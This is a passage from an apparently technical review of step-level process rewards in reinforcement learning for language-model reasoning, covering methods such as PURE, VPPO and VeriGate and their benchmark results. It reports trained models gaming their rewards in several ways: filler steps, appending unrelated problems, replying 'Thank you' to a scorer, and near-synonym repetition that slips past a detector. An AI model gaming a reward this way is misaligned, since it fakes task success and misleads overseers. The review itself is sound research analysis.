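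Another of the four rewards gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution, and normalised the results over all steps in the group. The model responded by putting its whole solution into a single step instead of adding extra ones. A correct step in a 20-step solution scores 0.05, while a correct one-step solution scores 1 for its only step, far above the group average. A fully correct solution totals 1 in both cases, so capping the total does not prevent this when the scheme compares individual steps. Step-level scoring also cannot show where an error occurs in a solution that has only one step.

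Rahman and colleagues found a third form of padding that does not depend on counting steps. When they set no rules for the format of a solution, models attempted the assigned problem and then appended an unrelated one that they could solve. The reward model gave full marks based on the appended problem, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one answer and no text after it prevented this.

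### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the sum itself is the main cause of the trouble. When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they commonly rank each solution by its lowest step score, because one bad step can ruin an argument. In training, they add the scores up instead. The paper's method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training as well. If step w has the lowest score of the n steps, the return from step t is

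$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led to it. Steps after it get nothing. In the example below, the model writes a three-step solution with a mistake in the second step, then adds a filler step that the process reward model scores highly.

| Step | Score | Sum, without filler | Minimum, without filler | Sum, with filler | Minimum, with filler |
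|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 (mistake) | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Filler | 0.6 | | | 0.6 | 0 |

Summing the rewards lets the filler raise the return of every earlier step by 0.6, which gives the mistake a positive return. The filler doesn't change returns computed with the minimum, and an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

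In practice PURE uses an approximation that leaves the rest of the training code alone. It multiplies each score by a weight that grows steeply as the score falls, and then adds up the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the three scores in the example become roughly 0.000, −0.400 and 0.000. Multiplying the scores is another common way to rank solutions. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in a blog post about the method that they did not do this because a product has the problem with negative scores described earlier and shrinks towards zero when a solution has many steps.

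Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an attempt to rotate a complex number, in which three planning steps precede six solving steps and the answer is wrong. Summation gave the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and gave all six solving steps negative returns. Training on such returns makes planning more likely and solving less likely. The model did learn to describe how it would solve a problem without working anything out, much like the "Understand pattern" steps in Gao and colleagues' example. PURE gave all nine steps negative returns, with the lowest at the first mistake.

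The main experiments used about 8,000 competition problems and a process reward model trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is for runs in which the training program had the answers to only a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Answer reward only (%) | Step scores only (%) | Step scores + some answers (%) |
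|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

When step scores were summed, training collapsed at step 25, even when the reward included some known answers. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Taking the minimum score instead kept training stable for more than 200 steps, and it needed about 30% as many steps as the answer reward to reach the same accuracy on a set of 500 problems. This is the clearest evidence that the way of combining scores matters, because both methods used the same process reward model.

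The comparison with the answer reward is less reliable. The 53.3% average depends heavily on one benchmark of 40 problems, on which the combined method scored 82.5% and the answer reward 60.0%. Over the other four benchmarks, the combined method's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B shrinks from 5.0 points to about 0.6, though on the other two models it stays near 3.5 points. The paper also reports the best saved checkpoint of each run, so a run that later collapsed is still scored at its peak.

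### How training with the minimum still collapsed

Every run that used step scores alone eventually collapsed. In the run the paper plots, the step reward rose sharply at training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless opening line a high score even when no solution follows.

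Summing the step rewards had encouraged the model to write too much. Using their minimum instead rewarded it for writing almost nothing, which makes sense because each new step could lower the minimum. Known answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to keep the main runs stable, since a harmless one-line reply such as "Thank you" never earns the reward for a correct answer.

A small change in the baseline produced a different failure. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step instead of an average over tokens, solutions with more steps lost more reward. Their software used blank lines to separate steps, so the model stopped writing blank lines and put everything into one very long step. Rahman and colleagues' model also ended up writing solutions as one long step, but for a different reason.

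Padding also came back in a run on Qwen2.5-7B that used some known answers and doubled the weight of the step scores. Training collapsed at step 365, four steps after long, highly repetitive solutions with right answers began to appear. The answer checker gave these solutions full marks, and the process reward model did not penalize them because its training data contained no such repetition. Cheng and colleagues tried scoring repetitive solutions as wrong, but this hardly helped because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector could not catch. A minimum stops filler from earning extra points, but it cannot discourage filler that the process reward model rates as sound.

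*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses PURE with a process reward model trained without step labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained this way averaged 4 points higher on three benchmarks than one trained on known answers. The paper repeats the earlier warning that using the minimum only delays reward hacking when step scores are the sole reward.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

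The repairs so far change how training uses the process reward model's scores. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) changed what the scores measure. They had six small models solve each problem with and without the opening part of a solution, and defined the value of that part as the improvement in the models' success rate. They then trained a scoring model to predict this value. During reinforcement learning, each new segment of reasoning earned the change in predicted value, so text that brought the solution no closer to an answer should earn about nothing.

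In a June 2026 test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO with an answer reward reached an average accuracy of 55.21%. Adding the scores of an ordinary process reward model lowered it to 53.55%, and adding the progress scores raised it to 58.09%. Without any answer reward, the gap was wider, with 47.89% for the ordinary scores and 57.21% for the progress scores. Under the ordinary scores, accuracy improved at first and later collapsed, as the model learned to write longer solutions that the process reward model rated highly. Gao and colleagues had described the same problem in 2024.

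The progress scores helped most on problems where the answer reward gives no training signal. Zhou and colleagues collected 5,700 problems that the untrained model failed in all 16 attempts. After 20 training steps on these problems, the model trained with progress scores alone scored about 21 points higher than the one trained using GRPO with the answer reward.

It is unclear which change caused the improvement. The progress scores differ from the ordinary ones both in what the scoring model learned to predict and in how the algorithm turned predictions into rewards. To separate these effects, the study would have needed a run that takes differences of ordinary correctness scores in the same way.

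The experiments support limiting the reward a model can get from extra steps, but they don't show that the limit has to be a penalty. Clip gives good steps zero and bad steps less than zero, so it changes the sign of the rewards and caps the total at the same time. Delta and the minimum also limit the total, and they prevented the early collapse too, but they let good steps keep positive scores.

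All of these experiments trained models of at most 7 billion parameters, using process reward models of at most 14 billion, on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In that setting the evidence of padding is strong, since separate teams found it with different algorithms and different process reward models. A far more capable process reward model might recognise "Understand pattern" as empty, but a more capable policy might also find filler that is harder to recognise. None of these studies tests whether padding would persist if both were more capable.

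### True but uninformative steps

Padding also appears outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques and rewards it for resembling critiques written by people. When the reward measured only how much of the human critique the model had covered, the model wrote too many critiques. The researchers switched to an F1 measure, which also penalizes unmatched critiques. Late in training, however, the model began to repeat the same critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check first for repeated arguments.

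The February 2026 study *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* encountered the same problem in question answering. It trained three models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters to answer questions from a supplied text. The answer scores +1 or −1, unlike in schemes where the answer score is never negative. The sentence faithfulness scores described earlier count only when the answer is right, and when it is wrong every token gets −1.

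In one example of padding from training, the model is asked which of two films, *Wild City* or *Codine*, has the director who was born earlier. It repeatedly names the two directors and remarks each time that this "aligns with" the information provided. It gives a date for each man once and never compares the dates. Nearly every sentence is faithful to the source, but very few help answer the question.

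The repair uses a model that measures similarity of meaning to compare each sentence with the earlier ones. If a faithful sentence is more than 0.9 similar to the closest earlier sentence, it loses 0.2 points. Further sentences that match the same earlier sentence lose 0.4, 0.6 and so on, but no sentence's score is reduced below zero. A model that keeps restating one fact would earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and then nothing. Zero is enough to discourage restatement here because the average in a group of mostly faithful sentences is well above zero. The method also has a separate penalty for repeating the same strings of words.

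The deduction for near-repeats applied fairly often during training, with trigger rates of 15.51%, 11.06% and 9.84% for the three models. Its measured benefit was modest. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had the most padding, removing the deduction lowered average answer accuracy from 62.28% to 61.12% and the share of faithful answers from 79.77% to 77.88%. Removing the penalty for repeated strings lowered accuracy much more, to 54.65%. Removing the method's resampling, which cuts a solution off at the first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from there, lowered it to 54.31%.

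These runs kept the other parts of the method in place, so they may understate what the deduction would do alone. The faithfulness figures also depend on automatic judges. In a check on 200 responses, the model that scored sentences during training had 86% precision and 83% recall against human annotators. A language model judged the faithfulness of the final answers, and the paper lists that judge's possible errors and biases as a limitation.

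## Experiments on where the penalty falls

Clip and PURE limit the reward a model can get by writing more steps, but they don't determine which steps to penalize when an attempt fails. An answer reward penalizes all of them, including the sound ones. This did little harm in the algebra example because the same correct lines also appeared in successful attempts. When a sound step appears only in failed attempts, nothing offsets the penalty. If a model tries an unusual but valid approach once and then makes an arithmetic error, training makes the whole approach less likely.

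Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, measured how much correct reasoning is penalized in failed attempts. They randomly sampled 3,000 failed attempts at competition mathematics problems from the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and used a process reward model to mark the first erroneous step in each. In 88% of the attempts, at least one correct step came before the error, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the attempt.

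These figures depend on where the process reward model places the first error. The researchers compared its placements on 300 attempts with those of OpenAI's o1, which was also given the reference answer. The two models agreed on the first error in 60% of cases. The process reward model placed it earlier than o1 in 25% and later in 9%, so the true share of correct work may be somewhat higher than 34%.

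The correct part of a failed attempt was often a good place to restart. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, a partly trained model made 32 attempts at each problem. The researchers then restarted it 32 times from the end of the correct part of each failed attempt. The model solved eight problems only after a restart and one only in the original attempts. However, the comparison gave restarts an advantage, because a problem with 32 failed attempts could get up to 1,024 continuations. The model might have solved some of the eight with that many fresh attempts.

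### Rewarding the steps before the first error

The method in *Save the Good Prefix*, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses the process reward model only to locate the first error in a failed attempt. It treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. How far a step scores from 0.8 makes no difference.

A right answer earns 1, as usual. In a failed attempt, the last token before the error earns α, a number between 0 and 1, and every other token earns 0. The algorithm credits each token with the rewards that come at or after it, so the value of token t is

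$$v_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha & \text{if the answer is wrong and } t \text{ comes before the first error} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong and } t \text{ comes at or after the first error} \end{cases}$$

The baseline is the average of these values, taken first over the tokens of each attempt and then over the group. VPPO subtracts this baseline but does not divide by the spread.

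Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Each failed attempt has three steps of equal length, with the error in the third, and α is 0.5, as in the paper. A failed attempt then averages 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.33. The table gives the advantages for different numbers of right answers, and its last column gives them for an answer reward alone. Neither calculation divides by the spread.

| Right answers out of 8 | VPPO: right attempts | VPPO: steps 1 and 2 of a failed attempt | VPPO: step 3, the error | Answer reward alone: all steps of a failed attempt |
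|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.17 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.17 | −0.33 | −0.83 | −0.75 |

This scheme has no negative rewards, but the erroneous step gets a negative advantage in every row. The sound steps always have an advantage 0.5 higher than the erroneous step's, but in this example VPPO makes them less likely once more than a quarter of the attempts succeed.

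Liu and colleagues raise any negative advantage on sound steps to zero when training an instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow requests. This lifted average accuracy from 44.0% to 44.8%. The same change lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points on two base models, which lack instruction tuning. The researchers attribute the difference to more capable models writing better openings, which should be shielded more from the penalty.

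The first row of the table covers the case where the model learns nothing from an answer reward. The paper includes a theorem about an extreme version of this case, in which a solution consists of H choices between two options and only one sequence of choices is right. With an answer reward alone, the number of attempts needed grows at least as fast as 2^H/H, because the model learns nothing until it finds the whole correct sequence by chance. With VPPO, the number grows roughly in proportion to H, because the model can learn one choice at a time. The proof assumes that the first error is always located correctly.

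In practice, the process reward model does not always find the first error. On 1,700 wrong solutions with known first errors, it picked the right step in 63% of cases, an earlier step in 25%, a later one in 7% and no step in 4.5%. Liu and colleagues regard only the late picks as harmful, since those reward an erroneous step. But when the model picks too early a step, VPPO still penalizes correct steps, and this happens in about a quarter of failed attempts.

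The method also produced its own form of padding. The prompt told the model to number its steps, and a step that contained an error received no reward, even if it began with several correct lines. By splitting its work into smaller steps, the model received α for more of its text. One solution to a short algebra problem ran to 26 steps. The researchers fixed this by leaving the end of the correct part unrewarded, over a length equal to that of the question. A model trained this way solved the same problem in four steps, and average accuracy with the smaller base model rose from 34.4% to 35.4%. This length worked best of the three they tried, but they give no theoretical reason for it.

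The main results are average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO without division by the spread (%) | VPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 37.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

The fourth column is the fairer comparison, because VPPO drops the division too. VPPO beat it by 1.4, 1.0 and 1.5 points. On the 8-billion-parameter model, about three-quarters of the gain came from a single contest, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 12.9%. The average gain on the other seven benchmarks was 0.3 points. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. Results varied little for α between 0.3 and 0.7, but at 0.9 the smaller base model fell to 33.0%, below plain GRPO. At that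 setting, a failed attempt with a long correct opening receives nearly as much reward as a right answer.

### Reducing the penalty on steps that are probably sound

VPPO needs a process reward model. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, judged search agents' steps without one, using the documents that each search returned. If a search in a failed attempt fetches the same documents as a search in a successful attempt at the same question, it was probably sensible. By this measure, 44% of the intermediate steps that GRPO penalised while training Qwen2.5-7B were probably sound. The share was higher in the early rounds of searching, where a good step is followed by more steps that can spoil the attempt.

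Let c be the share of a step's documents that also appear in a successful attempt. The method changes only negative advantages:

$$A' = A\,(1-c) \quad \text{if } A < 0$$

If a step has an advantage of −0.6 and two of the three documents its search returns also appeared in successful attempts, its advantage becomes −0.2. If all three had appeared there, the step would receive no penalty. Searches that nearly repeat earlier ones keep their full penalty, because otherwise the model could reissue a good query without being penalized.

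The overlap is a reasonable guide to quality. A language model acting as judge rated 17% of steps as helpful when none of their documents overlapped, and 83% when all of them did. Human raters found 89% of the steps with full overlap helpful. Replacing the overlap with scores from the language model hardly changed the results, but each training step took 67% longer and the training used three times as many processors.

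On Qwen2.5-7B, the average F1 score over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 49.2 under GRPO to 56.7. The GRPO run began producing nonsense at step 58 of 205, so its score comes from an early checkpoint, which contributed to the gap. The method also stops training the model on the tag that opens each piece of reasoning, which alone brought the score to 52.6. Softening the penalties then raised it to 56.3, and rebalancing the rewards and penalties on the final answer brought it to 56.7.

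In a control run, Wu and colleagues halved every negative advantage on intermediate steps, whether or not the step looked sound, and reached a score of 55.1. Targeting the reduction at steps that were probably sound raised the score by about another 1.6 points. If the control kept the method's other two changes, as the description suggests, weakening penalties in general accounts for at least as much of the improvement as choosing which ones to weaken.

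The rule only works when at least one attempt at a question succeeds. Through most of the training, 25% to 30% of questions had no successful attempt, and the steps in attempts at those questions kept their ordinary GRPO penalties.

### Letting the answer decide the sign

The sign rule for search agents in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* comes from a simple sum. If a judge model rates a step q, from 0 to 1, and a is the answer score of 0 or 1, the step reward is

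$$r_{\text{step}} = q + a - 1$$

A step rated 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if the answer is right and −0.1 if it is wrong. A step rated 0.2 gets 0.2 or −0.8. Good steps in a failed attempt are still penalized, but much less than bad ones.

The rule also discourages steps while the model is weak. If the model answers correctly with probability p, and a step's rating q is independent of whether the answer is correct, the step's average reward is q + p − 1. At a success rate of 40%, a step needs a rating above 0.6 for its average reward to be positive. In one training run, the model searched more at first and then settled on one search per question. The paper attributes this to the questions, which need only one search, but the rule would also favor fewer searches.

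Without the adjustment, training on raw step ratings and answer scores gave an average accuracy of 38.4% on three benchmarks. Adding the ratings to the answer score gave 44.6%, and the adjusted rewards gave 49.1%. Across all seven benchmarks, the method scored 37.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.7% for the best method trained on answers alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 40.0% and 38.1%.

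The judge used for these results was right about only 61% of steps on the paper's own test. Surprisingly, it still helped, probably because the rule limits the harm it can do. Even the highest rating cannot earn a positive reward when the answer is wrong.

### Penalties that a program can check

In some tasks, a program can recognise certain bad steps without a learned judge. *Every Step Counts*, the study on database queries, gives invalid and repeated calls a score of zero and valid calls a score between 1 and 2, depending on how much of the correct result they retrieve. If four calls in a group score 1.8, 1.6, 1.7 and 0, normalisation turns the zero into an advantage of −1.72 and the other scores into advantages between +0.44 and +0.71.

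Before normalising, the method averages each call's score with the value of what follows, so that a query that only explores the database gets credit for the success it leads to. A low score also lowers the value of the calls before it. If a call that scores 1.8 comes just before a last call that scores 0, the earlier call's value drops to 0.9.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this scheme averaged 81.4 on a set of query-writing benchmarks, compared with 78.2 for GRPO. The gain over DAPO, an improved variant of GRPO that also uses only answer rewards, was about half as large. On one benchmark, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.4% without the zero for invalid and repeated calls, and to 66.0% without any step rewards.

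### Using step scores only where attempts fail

*VeriGate* protects right answers from faulty step scores in another way, by using the scores only when the answers give no guidance. If some attempts at a question succeed and others fail, training is ordinary GRPO. If all of them fail, each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, normalised over the group. If all of them succeed, the method uses no step scores.

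Often, every attempt in a group fails. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 46% of problems in the MATH benchmark and 83% of those in a harder set. One pass through the data with GRPO lowered these shares only to 40% and 78%.

The paper compares versions with and without the gate. Averaging its scores on six benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model gives the following figures.

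| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO with answer reward | 24.8 |
| Product of the step scores as the reward, no gate | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores as the reward, with gate | 26.7 |
| Separate step scores, no gate | 21.7 |
| Separate step scores, with gate (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

The gate mattered far more than how credit was assigned within an attempt. Even the crude product of step scores beat GRPO when combined with the gate, but both kinds of step score did worse than using no step scores when the gate was absent.

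The paper's reported improvement of about 20% is an average of relative gains. The gain over GRPO was 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark.

In principle, the sums inside the gate can favour longer attempts. If two failed attempts have four and eight steps, and every step scores 0.5, the first step gets a sum of 2 in the short attempt and 4 in the long one, while the group average is 1.9. Training would then favour the early steps of the long attempt, although all the steps are equally good. The paper proves that adding a constant to every sum changes nothing, but the proof doesn't cover adding a constant to every step score, which can still favour longer attempts. The gate limits this effect because the step scores are ignored as soon as one attempt succeeds.

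On a set of problems that the model still failed after one pass of GRPO, an independent process reward model gave VeriGate's solutions an average score of 0.14, against 0.03 for solutions from training on the product of step scores. The higher-scoring reasoning had not yet led to more correct answers, with 1.6% correct for VeriGate and 1.7% for training on the product.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* keeps the step scores active for every question but adjusts them in failed attempts. It first combines an attempt's step scores into a single number S. If the answer is wrong, it subtracts the average over the wrong attempts in the group:

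$$\tilde S_i = S_i - \text{mean}(S \text{ over wrong attempts})$$

Right attempts keep their full score, and the algorithm adds a multiple of the resulting score to the ordinary advantage. In the paper's example, a model must find the maximum value of a fraction with four variables. It assumes the variables are equal and answers 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The write-up is fluent, and the process reward model gives it 0.736. The wrong attempts in that group average 0.643, and subtracting this average reduces the bonus to 0.093.

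This removes the general reward for fluent but failed attempts and distinguishes better failures from worse ones. But each attempt has only one score, so correct opening steps are rewarded or penalized the same as the mistake that follows them.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with eight attempts per question solved 74.9% of a 500-problem test set, compared with 69.7% for DAPO with sixteen attempts. That gap reflects the whole method, including a penalty for fluctuating step scores. On one contest, the version without the subtraction scored the same.

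### Step rewards that lowered accuracy

The same papers contain a good deal of evidence against step rewards, mostly in their results for competing methods. In their tests of VPPO, Liu and colleagues also trained three models with a reward that was 80% average step score and 20% answer score. All three scored lower than with GRPO, by 1.4 to 3.1 points.

A second design gave a failed attempt more credit the later its first error came. It did worse than GRPO on both base models and about as well on the instruction-tuned one. This test is weaker than it seems because, with the constants the paper reports, the credit for a failed attempt is always below 0.0001. If any attempt in the group succeeds, such small credit can hardly matter. If they all fail, dividing by the spread of the group's rewards can magnify the tiny differences into full-sized updates.

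Wu and colleagues trained search agents with four earlier methods that add signals for intermediate steps. Two scored slightly below GRPO, at 48.4 and 47.8 against 49.2, even though the GRPO run had collapsed early. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* tried three general-purpose models in place of its own trained judge. A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with these models reached 32.6% to 34.9% accuracy, compared with 37.6% for an agent trained on answers alone. One of the models had 235 billion parameters and often failed to return a usable score.

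In all these cases the researchers were comparing their own method with others, so they had less reason to tune the others well. The failures are still hard to dismiss, because they come from several teams and match the collapses under raw step scores described earlier.

Training may also get some of the benefit of step rewards without scoring any steps. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) studies puzzles that require long chains of deduction. In one kind, the model works out the price of a dish from a series of price comparisons. Half of the puzzles lack a necessary link, and the right response to those is "Unknown". Untrained models of up to 3 billion parameters solved almost none of the answerable puzzles with chains longer than six links. GRPO also worked poorly, because a group of attempts provides no learning signal when all of them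 fail.

The remedy, called ANCHOR, inserts a correct worked solution into every group. With one inserted solution and seven failures, GRPO gives the solution an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Learning can start again, but every sound step in the failures receives the same −0.38 as the errors. The method also needs a worked solution for each training question. The puzzles come with one because a program generates them, but most training questions have only a final answer.

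### DeepSeek's objections

The best-known case against step rewards comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers had introduced GRPO and tested step scores with it in *DeepSeekMath*. The company's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among the methods that did not work, and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned scorer encourages reward hacking, and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

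The later designs answer the first objection only for agents that use tools, because a search or database call has a clear beginning and end. In mathematics, VPPO required the model to number its steps, and the model responded by splitting them. The paper lists the dependence on this format as a limitation.

There is more progress on the second objection. Locating the first error is easier than giving every step a meaningful score, and researchers can measure how well a process reward model does it. Document overlap and syntax checks don't need a learned judge. But a model that locates the first error with 63% accuracy still often penalizes the wrong step, and the problem gets worse as the questions get harder. *VeriGate* found that step scores matched the correctness of answers fairly well on a standard test set, but that many correct solutions received low scores on a more difficult one.

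The third objection has been answered best. VPPO caps the reward for a failed attempt, VeriGate's gate turns off step scores when answers can guide training, and the sign rule for search agents gives failed attempts no positive step rewards. A misleading score can therefore do less harm than if it were simply added to the return. None of these methods retrains its scorer during reinforcement learning, and a training step with VPPO took only about 1.1 times as long as with GRPO. The step-splitting shows that hacking can still occur under a cap, but in that case it lowered accuracy by about one point and did not ruin the model.

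These experiments don't show whether penalizing bad steps would be worthwhile in a model as large as R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The largest model they tested has 30 billion. Where the papers tested more than one size, the gain over training on answers alone usually shrank as the model grew. For database queries, it fell from 3.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.0 at 8 billion and 1.6 at 30 billion. The gain also shrank for VeriGate, VPPO on base models and the sign rule for search agents, each tested at two sizes. The method of Wu and colleagues was the exception. It gained more on a 7-billion-parameter model than on a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family, but the larger model's GRPO run had collapsed much earlier. Two or three sizes per method are too few to establish a trend, and none of these papers contradicts DeepSeek's judgement about training at R1's scale.

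## Experiments on what penalties do to variety and length

A penalty makes some text less likely without specifying what the model should write instead. The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, so any probability a penalised token loses goes to other tokens. Which tokens gain it affects how varied the model's attempts are. Variety matters most on hard questions, where a model may need many different attempts before one succeeds.

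### Where the lost probability goes

A language model gives every possible next token v a number z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the model draws token y, the logarithm of its probability is z_y minus the logarithm of that sum. The derivative with respect to each logit is then

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_y}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1-\pi_y & \text{if } v = y \\ -\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

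The basic update rule multiplies these derivatives by the advantage. With an advantage of −1, the logit of y falls in proportion to 1 − π_y, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own token's probability. An advantage of +1 reverses these changes.

Suppose the model in the algebra example has written "x =" and only four tokens can follow. The token 7 is wrong, 14 is correct, 28 would begin "28/2", which is also correct, and "the" is nonsense. Each of the last three columns shows the result of one update with a step size of 1, starting from the same probabilities. The bottom row gives the entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly.

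| Token | Before | After penalising "7" | After rewarding "14" | After penalising "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 28 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.99 |

Penalising 7 lowers its probability by 0.18, and about three-quarters of that goes to 14, the most likely alternative. The nonsense token gains almost nothing. Rewarding 14 takes probability from all the others, including 28, which would also have led to a correct answer. If training repeats such rewards often enough, the model ends up with only one way of answering.

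In the last column, penalising the unlikely token "the" mostly raises the probability of the most likely token, here the wrong answer 7, and makes both right continuations slightly less likely. A penalty can therefore reduce variety as well as preserve it. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same pattern in real training. Strengthening the penalty on high-probability tokens in wrong attempts raised entropy, and strengthening it on low-probability tokens lowered entropy.

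### Training on penalties alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) report the best-known experiment on this question in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They separated the rewards and penalties of ordinary training into two runs. One run gave right attempts +1 and ignored wrong ones, and the other gave wrong attempts −1 and ignored right ones. Every token in a wrong attempt got the same penalty, including those in sound steps.

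The researchers had to turn off the usual normalisation, which would have reduced scores that are all −1 to zero. Without normalisation, the model would learn nothing from a wrong answer that scored 0.

They measured variety with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model makes n attempts and c are right, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

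Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, so Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If one of a model's four attempts at a problem is right, Pass@1 is 25% and Pass@2, calculated by drawing two of those four at random, is 50%. At large k, a model does well only if its attempts cover many different approaches.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH benchmark and on AIME 2025, a contest with 30 problems.

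| Training | MATH, Pass@1 (%) | MATH, Pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025, Pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025, Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted mixture | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, a model trained only with penalties came within a point of GRPO on Pass@1 and scored no lower than the untrained model on Pass@256. Training with rewards alone lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points. The contest results show the same pattern but are much weaker evidence, because penalties alone and GRPO differ by only one problem at Pass@256.

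Entropy on held-out problems stayed close to the untrained model's level when training used only penalties, fell quickly when it used only rewards, and fell more gradually under GRPO and PPO. These results are consistent with the softmax calculation.

The contrast was sharper with a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can solve 94.5% of MATH problems in its "thinking" mode. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off to see whether training could bring out ability it already had. It reached 94.0% with penalties alone and 93.9% with GRPO, but did not improve with rewards alone. They also trained a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their general conclusion for all three is that penalties alone improve on the untrained model at values of k up to 256.

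Penalties alone could succeed because Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of MATH problems on the first attempt before this training, so probability taken from wrong attempts could move to correct ones. Zhu and colleagues similarly describe the method as refining what a model knows rather than adding new behaviour. Penalties alone would probably help much less with a model whose most likely alternatives are also wrong.

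The weighted mixture in the last row, which the paper calls Weighted-REINFORCE, keeps the full penalty for wrong attempts and reduces the reward for right ones to 0.1. On AIME 2025 it had the best score at every k except 1, where training on rewards alone did better. Training on penalties alone noticeably lowered performance when continued for hundreds of updates, and the weighted mixture avoided this.

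### Replications and collapses

GRPO already contains penalties, so why does it lose variety? Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, trace this to the fact that its positive and negative advantages cancel. They treat each whole attempt b as one option in a softmax, and derive the change in its logit h:

$$\Delta h_b = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[b \text{ sampled}]\,A_b - C\,\pi_b\big), \qquad C = \sum_{\text{sampled}} A_i$$

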